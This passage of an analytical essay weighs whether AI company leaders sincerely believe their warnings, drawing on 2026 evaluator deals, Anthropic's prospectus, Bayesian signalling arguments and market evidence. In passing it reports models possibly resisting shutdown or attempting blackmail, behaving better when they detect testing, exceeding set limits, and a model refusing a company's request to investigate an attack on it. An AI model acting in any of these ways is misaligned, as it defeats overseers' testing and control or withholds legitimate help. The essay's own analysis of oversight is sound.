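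He said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also said he had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time, and so would have had no good use for the extra time. He compared studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This explanation answers the charge that he simply ignored his own warning until 2026, though a critic may find it convenient.

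Cyprus Mail reported that the head of Microsoft had joined those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI in calling for slower development. The endorsements had little substance, however. Musk's entire endorsement was "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither he nor Altman endorsed the whole plan. Altman did promise evaluators, which anyone could check, and he didn't make that promise conditional on what other companies did.

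Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic kept competing. OpenAI released Astra nine days before the essay, although it limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Cyprus Mail reported that OpenAI was considering a funding round that would double its valuation to $1.5 trillion. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. It also cut the price of its Opus models by 20% that month, following a much larger cut by OpenAI in July, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

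By the time Amodei wrote, Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and had confidentially sent its draft papers to the American securities regulator in June. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported that the prospective $2 trillion valuation was more than double the estimate for May.

The release of Opus 5.5 doesn't contradict the essay. Anthropic must have trained the model before Amodei published, and he had said progress would continue. But the release does raise the question of whether Anthropic is accelerating the field needlessly. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models had lost ground to OpenAI's over the summer, so the company had some catching up to do. However, he judged Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, and a company that takes the lead gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Amodei conceded in November that "being ahead also accelerates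 the field". He thinks the lead is worth it because the leading company has more influence on the others' safety practices.

Amodei gave an example of that influence. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that recruits may name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. He also notes that, by Amodei's account, the method also works for a company in second place, though less strongly, which weakens the case for being first.

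### Letting the inspectors in

The promise of evaluators is the easiest part of the September plan to check, because it was the part companies could carry out alone. On 15 October, 33 days after the essay, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had begun work with access like an employee's.

The terms of METR's outside evaluation of Anthropic are fairly strong. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. They can't see customer data, legally privileged papers or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can redact narrowly defined details, but METR can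 publicly object to the redactions.

Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, but its other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing a chapter on biological and chemical weapons and still needs Anthropic's permission to publish. The companies also choose their own evaluators.

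OpenAI took longer and delivered less. On 16 November, about nine weeks after Altman's promise, it signed agreements with four outside assessors. It presented the agreements as its way of meeting a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them, but said that the terms fell short of employee-level access. He hoped that fuller access would follow in a later phase. He has since written that neither company gives evaluators everything that "employee-like access" suggests, because both have intellectual property to protect.

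The difference in access could decide whether inspection works. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model may also do harm while only the company's own staff are using it, or detect that it is being tested and behave better. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it wants to work as an embedded evaluator and is one of OpenAI's four assessors. But its main point matches the public record, which shows that the attack happened during a test inside OpenAI, months before anyone could buy Astra.

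The rest of Amodei's plan had barely begun by late November. His proposed law to control the pace of the whole industry was still an outline, and the only progress he could cite on China was a hotline for reporting incidents. He also wrote that Anthropic had voluntarily taken some first steps towards what the law would require.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A company that sells shares in the United States must file a prospectus that describes the business and what could go wrong with it. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so it is a good place to check whether a company gives them the same warning it gives the public. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October.

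Anthropic warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It said that models might resist being shut down or even try blackmail, and that a flaw passed from one generation of AI to the next could be hard to detect or repair. It also told investors that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after releasing it, in a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

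The discussion of risks fills 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported that SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages in its own. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly because a disclosed risk is harder to sue over, so the page count overstates how much a company is confessing. Many of the 93 pages deal with ordinary matters such as keeping staff, and even some of the alarming sentences end with a warning that the event "could adversely affect our business".

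Mowshowitz read the filing closely and thought it played down the danger. He wrote that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats the difficulty of aligning AI mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. David Hsu of the Wharton business school, however, told CBS News that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability might outpace safety. Both descriptions can be right, since a company can disclose a danger and still make it sound manageable.

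The passages about speed are more revealing. In the draft that The Indian Express described, Anthropic told investors that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. Yeni Şafak reported that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter. Mowshowitz concluded that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. In September, Amodei had written that companies must pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

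The sharpest conflict between Anthropic's warning and its conduct is that it is automating its own research. Someone who accepts the replacement reply could say that Anthropic must do this because its rivals are doing it. In that case Amodei should be pressing for a joint limit on automating research, and he did include a speed limit on self-improvement in the law he proposed in November. But he hasn't offered to hold Anthropic to a stated limit as soon as named rivals accept it.

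Anthropic's spending commitments point the same way. By the time its shares began trading on 19 November, it had agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The obligations run as far as 2045, The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) reported. At the pace of the third quarter, when revenue was $16.96 billion, the total equals about 13 years of sales:

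895.4 ÷ (4 × 16.96) ≈ 13.2

Someone who expected to slow down soon would hesitate to sign contracts it takes fast growth to pay for. But the contracts don't make a pause impossible. About $70 billion falls due in the first year. Anthropic held $131.8 billion at the end of September and expected $79.4 billion from the share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Together that is about three times the first year's bill, before any revenue. During a pause, Anthropic could also use the computers to serve existing customers or study the safety of existing models.

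Anthropic defends itself by saying its rivals are worse, which makes one of its contracts especially odd. It has agreed to pay SpaceXAI, the owner of Musk's Grok models, up to $120.5 billion for computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. At full capacity that is about $3.1 billion a month, which Musk could spend on building more AI. Anthropic could reply that SpaceXAI might otherwise have used that computing power to train a competing model. Which effect is larger depends on what Musk does with the money.

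On the day the shares began trading, Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and would not bend to business or political pressure. Unlike most of the September plan, this promise doesn't depend on other companies. It seems to go further than the prospectus, which Mowshowitz had read as saying that Anthropic would admit evaluators regardless of what others did but would slow down only if the industry did.

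Breaking it will also be harder to excuse. Anthropic's seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes, so outside shareholders can't order them to speed up. If the company later rushes a model out, Amodei won't be able to say the stock market forced him to.

### Filling in every row

A careless reader could find support for almost any view of Anthropic. An admirer would list the METR team, the paused training environments, the candid prospectus and the listing-day promise. A critic would list the abandoned pledge, the release of Opus 5.5, the price cut and the $895 billion. Everything on both lists is true. Filling in all five rows keeps a reader from leaving out the facts he dislikes.

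| What a believer would do | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Make a conditional commitment | Partly: backed a joint pause in June, without naming companies or dates | Partly: promised in 2018 to assist a better rival, but judges the conditions itself |
| Take costly precautions | Some: paused risky training for weeks after accidents | Some: paused training after accidents, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests |
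| Accept inspection | Largely: METR can publish without approval | Partly: four assessors, with less access than Altman promised |
| Keep earlier promises | Mixed: dropped the 2023 pause pledge, mostly kept the evaluator pledge | Mixed: never applied the charter clause, had not fully met the evaluator pledge by late November |
| Avoid needless acceleration | Doubtful: plans to automate its research, and went from catching up to leading soon after calling for a slowdown | Doubtful: released Astra while admitting that it was getting harder to understand |

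The rows aren't equally important, so adding them up would be a mistake. Neither company has made a conditional commitment, which counts heavily against both because making one would require so little of them. It is harder to condemn either company's speed without knowing what the other would have done.

Anthropic also says it has made sacrifices that aren't in the table. Amodei wrote in November that the company had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. The company told investors that its safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors, but that doesn't show that they have.

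One of the few available figures is for computing power. The Indian Express reported that in a sample week in July, Anthropic used 6% of its AI research and development computing power for safety. Safety work may need people more than chips, so this figure may understate the effort Anthropic puts into it. But Anthropic chose the week, and it didn't disclose in the draft how much it spends on safety research.

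The columns for Google DeepMind and xAI would be mostly empty. Cyprus Mail reported that Hassabis and Musk both supported outside access, but their support doesn't show that either company has let an evaluator in. Outlook India noted that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its development. A journalist could begin to fill the emptiest row by asking the head of each of the four companies which other companies would have to stop, and for how long, before theirs would stop too.

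## Inferring the size of the risk from builders' conduct

Many people infer that the danger from AI must be small because Amodei and Altman warn about it and keep building. They reason that the two men would stop if they believed AI might kill everyone. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, advised readers to "watch their actions, not their words". He suspected that some builders confess to making something terrible because it makes their work sound important. Separately, he also argued that AI is code, which has no desires and stays under human control.

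The argument depends on two inferences. The first is that a leader who builds AI doesn't believe his own warning, and the second is that AI is fairly safe because he doesn't believe it is dangerous. Either inference can fail without the other, since a leader may keep building AI even though he fears it, or may be wrong to think it is safe.

### From conduct to belief

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing when it is false. A man selling a used car will say the engine is sound whether or not it is. If he also promises to pay for any repairs in the next year, the buyer learns much more, because that promise would be expensive for a seller who knew the engine was failing. The promise is a costly signal, an act that someone would be unlikely to take without holding the belief they profess.

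An expensive act is a costly signal only if it's harder for people who lack the quality it's meant to show. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a degree can show an employer that a graduate is able even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able students find it easier to finish. If everyone found it equally hard, employers would learn nothing from it. Similarly, an AI company that spends heavily to keep out hackers protects its trade secrets whatever its leaders think about extinction, so we can infer little about their views from the spending.

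To weigh a leader's conduct, we have to estimate how likely it would be if he believed his warning and how likely it would be if he didn't. We can then use Bayes' rule to update the probability that he is sincere. The numbers below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

Imagine 200 heads of AI companies who all warn of catastrophe, of whom 100 believe it and 100 don't. Suppose that 80 of the believers would go on building, because they think someone worse would take over or because they like the money, and that 98 of the non-believers would. That makes 178 builders, of whom 80 are sincere:

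80 ÷ (80 + 98) ≈ 45%

Learning that a leader is building AI lowers the chance that he is sincere only from 50% to 45%.

The result depends mostly on how many believers would carry on:

| Believers who would go on building | Chance that a builder is sincere |
|---|---|
| 95% | 49% |
| 80% | 45% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 5% | 5% |

Someone who says "if they believed it, they would stop" is assuming something like the bottom row, while someone convinced by the replacement reply is assuming something like the top one. They already agree that the leader is still building, so repeating it can't settle their disagreement. The listener's conclusion also depends on how sincere they thought the leader was beforehand. With the 80% figure, a listener who was 90% sure of a leader's sincerity should drop to 88%, and one who was 20% sure should drop to 17%.

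A sacrifice can matter much more. Suppose a leader gives something up, and 30% of believers would do the same but only 10% of non-believers. The act is three times as likely from a believer, so it raises a listener's estimate that he believes from 50% to 75%. If she had already lowered her estimate to 45% because he builds AI, the act raises it to 71%. An act ten times as likely from a believer would raise a 50% estimate to 91%, while one only 1.2 times as likely would raise it to 55%.

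Two acts that are each three times as likely from a builder who believes the warnings as from one who doesn't would raise the probability that the builder believes them from 50% to 90%, but only if the acts are independent. The pauses of summer 2026 followed accidents, so each was probably closer to 1.2 times as likely from a believer than to three times, and two pauses after one accident should count roughly as one.

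Words alone can also be informative if the speaker has no reason to mislead. A passenger who says she wants to get off at the next stop is almost certainly telling the truth. Company heads may have commercial reasons to warn, so their warnings can't be trusted as readily, except perhaps those made privately to a friend.

### What a builder thinks he adds

The assumption that 80% of believers would carry on looks less generous once we separate the total risk from the marginal risk, which is the change that one company's decision makes to the total.

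Suppose the head of a company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and that closing his company would lower it to 19.5%. He will build if he cares more about what he gains from building than about that half a percentage point. He would face much the same choice if he thought closing would lower the chance from 60% to 59.5%. So if we know roughly what he gains, we can infer from his decision to build a rough ceiling on the risk he thinks he adds, but not whether he thinks the total risk is 1% or 60%.

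A selfish person would accept a half-percentage-point risk of everyone dying for fairly little money. American government departments usually value a prevented death at somewhat more than $10 million. At $10 million, that risk to his own life is equivalent to losing $50,000, which a well-paid AI researcher can earn in a month or two. But the same risk to eight billion people amounts to 40 million expected deaths. If he believes those numbers and builds for the money anyway, his choice shows how little he cares about strangers and should not make them feel safer.

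*Making Sense of the Death Race* describes an engineer who expects everyone to die, thinks his own work hardly changes the odds, and enjoys a six- or seven-figure salary in the meantime. The page is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. They admit that such simple explanations often misread real people, but they think this one may contain "a grain of truth".

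Some people might build AI even if all the risk came from their own system. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an article in New Scientist, suggests that many would accept a 1% chance of killing everyone for a 99% chance of becoming "phenomenally rich and powerful". This is an untested guess about human nature, but a plausible one.

A builder may also want something that most of his listeners don't. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) could think of only two reasons to build something with a 25% chance of wiping out humanity: the replacement reply and the hope of living forever. According to openparliament.ca, Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity and see this as the next step in evolution. Someone who wants that could build faster because he thinks extinction is very likely.

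### From belief to fact

Suppose we knew for certain that a leader thinks the danger is small. We should lower our own estimate only to the extent that he would be less likely to think so if the danger were large.

The same kind of arithmetic shows how strong the argument is after both inferences. Suppose AI is either very dangerous or fairly safe, with even odds. Suppose also that 60% of leaders believe it is dangerous if it is, and 40% believe so if it is safe. As before, 80% of leaders who believe AI is dangerous build it, as do 98% of the others. Then about 87% of leaders would build AI if it were dangerous, and 91% if it were safe. Seeing one of them build it should therefore lower our estimate that AI is dangerous from 50% to 49%. If leaders were right 90% of the time, our estimate would fall to 46%.

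One reason to doubt that the builders are excellent judges of the risk is that people who think AI is terribly dangerous and that nobody should build it don't found AI companies. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem, which they called the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member's judgment determines what happens. In one of their examples, a group of scientists has accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too risky to publish the discovery, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows the details.

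An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. A hundred people could each found an AI company, and each will do so if they think the danger is below 5%. The true danger is 20%. Their estimates average 20% and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. About seven of them will guess below 5% and start companies. These seven are honest and calm, but they have underestimated the danger by more than 15 points. Even if the true danger were 30%, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of the hundred would build.

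The real founders don't quite fit this story, because several of them give high estimates of the danger. Selection may instead have favored people with high estimates of how much good their own company would do. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they told Altman and Musk, before the two founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also say they advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against pushing to make AI systems larger. All of these people feared AI, but only the ones who thought a new laboratory would help went on to run one.

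We should therefore expect the heads of safety-minded companies to be confident that they make the world safer, whether or not they do. This is a reason to discount the replacement reply, but not what they say about the total risk, which the people who refused to build AI also think is high.

The unilateralist's curse is weaker when people share their reasoning, and AI founders have been arguing with each other and with their critics for years. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg say someone who is keener to act than equally well-informed people should treat their reluctance as evidence that he is mistaken.

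Another reason for doubt is motivated reasoning, which means reasoning towards the conclusion one wants. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers said about one in 100, while managers said about one in 100,000. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles. The managers kept approving launches, which suggests that they did think the shuttle was safe, but their conduct was very poor evidence of the actual risk.

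The pattern at Anthropic seems to be the reverse, since Marks wrote that its senior people tend to be more worried. They usually have the most money at stake, so wishful thinking doesn't appear to have calmed them. It could instead have led them to believe that they are the right people to build AI, even if they can't persuade themselves that it is safe. Motives can also push an estimate of the risk up, because the job of preventing extinction is more important if extinction is likely.

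Still, insiders may know things that the rest of us don't. They use new models months before the public does, and they know which safety methods failed. OpenAI's staff knew before anyone outside the company that GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its limits. But the chance of extinction also depends on systems nobody has built yet and on what governments do, and insiders have no special insight into either. Many may not have thought much about the question. *Facing AI extinction* says that AI researchers often don't know the arguments that AI could kill everyone.

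Surveys of people who don't build frontier AI also provide evidence about the size of the risk. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. These researchers are also self-selected, since they chose to work on AI, but most of them have no frontier company to defend. Their answers would be almost as strong as evidence even if a quarter of the builders were lying.

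The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport wants to assess the risk without considering what the builders think. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, written the day after the Anthropic researchers' posts, he says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with him about nearly everything here, but they too think that questions about the motives of company heads "can't tell us much about the dangers themselves". This goes a little too far. If a surgeon refuses to undergo an operation she performs on others, her patients learn something about its risk, though they would learn more from the survival figures.

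### Resignations, savings and a plot in Big Sur

Resignations may be better evidence of how dangerous builders think AI is than their continued work on it. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* lists Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". It also lists Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon. Turner objected to killer drones, so his resignation shouldn't count as evidence that he expects extinction. Leike went on to work at Anthropic, which suggests he objected more to how OpenAI built AI than to building it.

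Kokotajlo's case is the best costly signal of the four. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, and expected to lose shares that he said made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he didn't know it would when he refused.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each year 2% of the employees who fear catastrophe resign in public, as do 0.1% of those who don't fear it. If we start with even odds that an employee fears catastrophe, a public resignation raises the probability to 95%, while staying lowers it only to 49.5%. So the small number of resignations doesn't show that the thousands who stayed are unafraid.

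A resignation is much weaker evidence about AI than about the person who resigns. In a company of several thousand people, a few will be frightened enough to leave even if the danger is small. What they say they saw matters more than their departure. And if the most worried people keep leaving, the company's staff will be calmer in five years even if AI is no safer.

Whether AI researchers still pay into their pensions is a poor test of how large they think the risk is, at the odds most of them give. Suppose a worker would save half her money for retirement if she were certain to reach it. In the simplest textbook model of saving, if she sees a 10% chance that she and everyone else will be dead by then, she saves about 47% instead, a difference that would be hard to notice. If she put the chance at 70%, she would save 23%, so savings could help identify people with very high estimates. But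 a worker who expects AI to make everyone rich also has reason to save less.

Altman made a different kind of preparation. In a 2016 New Yorker profile quoted by Smith, he said he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and a big patch of land he could fly to in Big Sur, on the California coast. One of the disasters he had in mind was "A.I. that attacks us". These things are cheap for a rich man and would be just as useful in a pandemic. They are some evidence that he took the collapse of society seriously, but not that he was preparing for extinction, since they wouldn't help if AI killed everyone.

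### What bond prices can show

Investors risk their own money on the future, so their conduct might be more informative than that of people who build AI for a living. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposed watching real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

Chow and colleagues argue that people who expect to die soon, or to be much richer soon, have little reason to save. Those who expect to be richer may also want to borrow. Either expectation makes lenders scarcer, so borrowers have to offer them more and real interest rates rise. The team tested the growth part of the argument using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, along with inflation forecasts covering 89 countries. Countries and years with higher expected growth tended to have higher long-term real rates.

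Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had first made the argument in an online post. Real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the world in that time or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) also checked interest rates and share prices for signs that investors expected AGI. It suggested that people who expected doom might bid up the price of things they could enjoy beforehand.

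In the standard model, a yearly chance of extinction raises the yearly real interest rate by about the same amount. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, so if every investor in the world agreed with him, the ten-year real rate would be about one percentage point higher, perhaps 3% instead of 2%. A change in government borrowing or central bank policy can easily move the rate that much. So although low rates are strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect an upheaval, they are weak evidence that investors put the chance of one below one in ten.

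Bond prices also can't show whether investors expect AI to go very well or very badly. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) calls the extremes "doom" and "bliss", where bliss means growth so fast that nobody lacks anything. An extra dollar is worthless to someone who is dead and to someone who already has everything, so in the paper's model both outcomes have exactly the same effect on prices.

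A later version of their work, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracks US government bonds around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Interest rates on long-term bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Rates fell mainly around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner.

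We would see the opposite if each release had frightened investors. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.1 percentage points, or expected growth by about half that. But Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. AI may enrich people who already save a lot and want a safe place for their money, or it may improve the American government's finances and make its bonds safer. They say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data. They do conclude that investors as a group take seriously the possibility that AI will transform the economy.

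Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the theory on the grounds that economic growth "is not really one thing". A richer future would give people less reason to save if growth meant only more of what they have now, but they might save more if it brings new things worth waiting for, such as a treatment for ageing.

Investors may also not be thinking about extinction. When Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, asked an S&P analyst whether they cared about an AI apocalypse, he said "No". Mark Malek, an investment manager at Siebert, was far more worried about something like the faulty CrowdStrike software update, which erased a good part of that company's market value. This is rational, because an investor who correctly predicts the end of the world can't profit from the prediction. She has no financial reason to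 study the risk, so share prices won't reflect her estimate of it.

Business Today's *Machine vs. man* reported that many investors sold shares after Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown in September 2026. But a slowdown would cut the companies' profits even if AI were safe, so the sales aren't evidence that investors had become afraid of AI.

### Tyler Cowen's challenge to bet on doom

In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen tells people who fear AI to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and pays only in a crash. He says they can keep the rest of their money in ordinary investments and, if they turn out to be wrong, call the puts a mistaken insurance policy. Hardly any of them do this, and he suspects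 that deep down they feel "it really won't be that bad after all".

Cowen quotes the journalist Tom Chivers, who had given the usual reply. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, so he thinks betting against the market would be a terrible idea. He also sees some chance that AI will kill everyone, in which case the bet would be pointless.

Cowen answers that most bad scenarios would include a period of great alarm, when the owner of the puts could cash in. His point is much stronger for some fears than for others. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and thinks a long market crash would come first in a third of those cases. The puts would then pay off ahead of extinction in about 3% of futures, and in all of those he would die soon afterwards. *You can't really bet on doom*, a LessWrong post that grants Cowen part of his case, says such a person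 could enjoy his winnings for "a few months". Someone who expects an AI disaster that most people survive would have many years to spend the money, if the financial system still existed to pay it. Amodei's 25% covers disasters of that kind, so Cowen's challenge applies more strongly to him than to a person who fears only extinction.

Even so, not buying puts is weak evidence of disbelief. Many people who fear a war or a pandemic never hedge against it, because they are busy or find options confusing. If 97% of believers and 99% of non-believers own no such puts, learning that a person has none lowers the probability that they are sincere from 50% to 49.5%.

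Some people who worry about AI risk say they did bet. Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* sums up their answer as "We bought Nvidia. We got rich." Cowen is right not to accept bets of this kind, because a person who thinks AI will cure every disease would also buy Nvidia shares. The purchase shows only that the buyer expected AI to be important.

The economist Bryan Caplan bets against the end of the world by paying the pessimist first. Caplan (2017) sent Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. If Yudkowsky gained nothing from having the money early, the bet was worth taking only if he thought doom at least 50% likely. But if he would otherwise have borrowed the $100 for 13 years at 5% above inflation, he would have owed about $189, and the bet was worth taking at a 6% chance of doom. The sum was also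 tiny, and both men got publicity for their views, so the bet is better evidence of what they disagree about than of how strongly Yudkowsky believes it. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan says nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colburn accepted.

### Acts that would tell us more

A builder's act is evidence about the size of the danger only if he would have been unlikely to choose it had he thought differently, and if he was acting on something outsiders can't see. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign easily meets the first condition, but a reader still has to ask what he knew. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra does better on the second, because it followed tests that only the company had seen. That decision is evidence that this model was hard to control, but much weaker evidence about extinction.

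The same standard applies to acts that might reassure us. A leader who thinks AI is safe could accept unlimited legal liability for any damage his models do and buy insurance to cover it. If an insurer studied the company's internal tests and still offered cheap cover, it would be betting its own money that the models are safe. That would be good evidence that disasters on the scale of a hacked power grid are unlikely, but no evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

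A company can also spare readers from guessing at the size of the risk by publishing its test results, including the bad ones, or by letting evaluators such as METR publish them. Readers can judge these results without knowing what anyone at the company believes.

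## Judging whether the warnings are advertising or lobbying

A leader may believe a warning and still give it because it benefits the company. Critics suggest that warnings of catastrophe help AI companies by making their products look powerful, drawing attention away from harm AI already does, or bringing in rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. A company would speak and act differently depending on which of these benefits it wanted, so we can check each explanation against the record.

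### Warnings as advertising

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies seeking so much investment have to present their technology as the most powerful in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the human race. People who hear that AI could wipe out civilisation will assume it can also handle routine tasks such as managing their email. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not", but he accepts that the risks may be real.

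If the warnings were mainly advertising, we would expect them to have begun when the companies had something to sell, and to be loudest from the companies that sell the most. We would also expect the companies to emphasize what AI can do, and not to admit that they may be unable to control it.

AI companies didn't invent the fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, though they could still have found it useful. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, recalls spending months among people who gave the same warning just over a decade ago, when AI was hardly present in ordinary life. Their leading figure was Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher with no AI to sell. According to openparliament.ca, Krueger told the Canadian parliamentarians that the worry is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic, though he allowed that company heads may sometimes exaggerate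 to promote a product.

The biggest sellers also don't give the loudest warnings. Obsolete pointed out in late 2024 that nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and that Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech firm to say outright that AI could end humanity. Andy Jassy of Amazon praised generative AI at length in a letter to shareholders that year without mentioning extinction. Obsolete also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, in which Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm, so he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 and tried to get him to tone down his warnings. If fear of AI helped sell it, Zuckerberg would have had reason to welcome those warnings.

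This is good evidence against a Big Tech plot, but weaker evidence about Anthropic. Amazon already had customers in 2014, whereas a young company needs publicity. And by September 2026, the head of Microsoft had joined the calls for slower development.

Serazio's own research raises another difficulty. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs. Those he describes promote AI as a way to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. AI companies seem to present AI as helpful and harmless when they advertise to ordinary customers. Serazio could answer that the warnings of doom are meant for investors.

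The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* does make that claim, saying that the warnings excite investors and that huge fundraising often follows them. But AI companies raise money so often that almost any warning will come shortly before a new round. Share prices in the days after a warning are a better test, and Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, noted that AI shares fell during the September alarm. The fall counts against the claim, because successful advertising should raise share prices, but it doesn't refute it, since investors were also reacting to talk of a slowdown.

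Anthropic's prospectus offers evidence both for and against the view that the warnings are advertising. Mint reports that the founders wrote in a letter to investors that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good", which is very close to the pitch Serazio describes. But Anthropic also told investors that its public positions on safety and regulation could bring investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast, citing Politico. Those risks make the warnings a risky form of advertising. However, Anthropic's worst clash with the government, in which the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, was about its refusal to allow some military uses, not about extinction. Observer's *Major Tech Companies Are Quietly Warning of A.I. Risks in SEC Filings* (2024) also found that Meta,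 Microsoft and Google's parent company had listed AI risks for their investors two years earlier, and nobody accused them of advertising.

The effect on customers depends on which danger the warning describes. A business may well want an AI system capable enough to frighten people, but it won't want one that disobeys. Logan Graham leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. In an interview reported by Digi24's *Șeful Anthropic compară riscurile AI cu cele ale industriei tutunului*, he said that a customer wants a model that builds his business and earns him a billion, but doesn't want to wake up and find that it has locked him out of the company. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is therefore poor advertising.

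Caution can also lose a company sales. Townhall's *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Hugging Face tried to use Claude to investigate the attack on it, but Claude refused because of its safety rules, so the company turned to a Chinese model.

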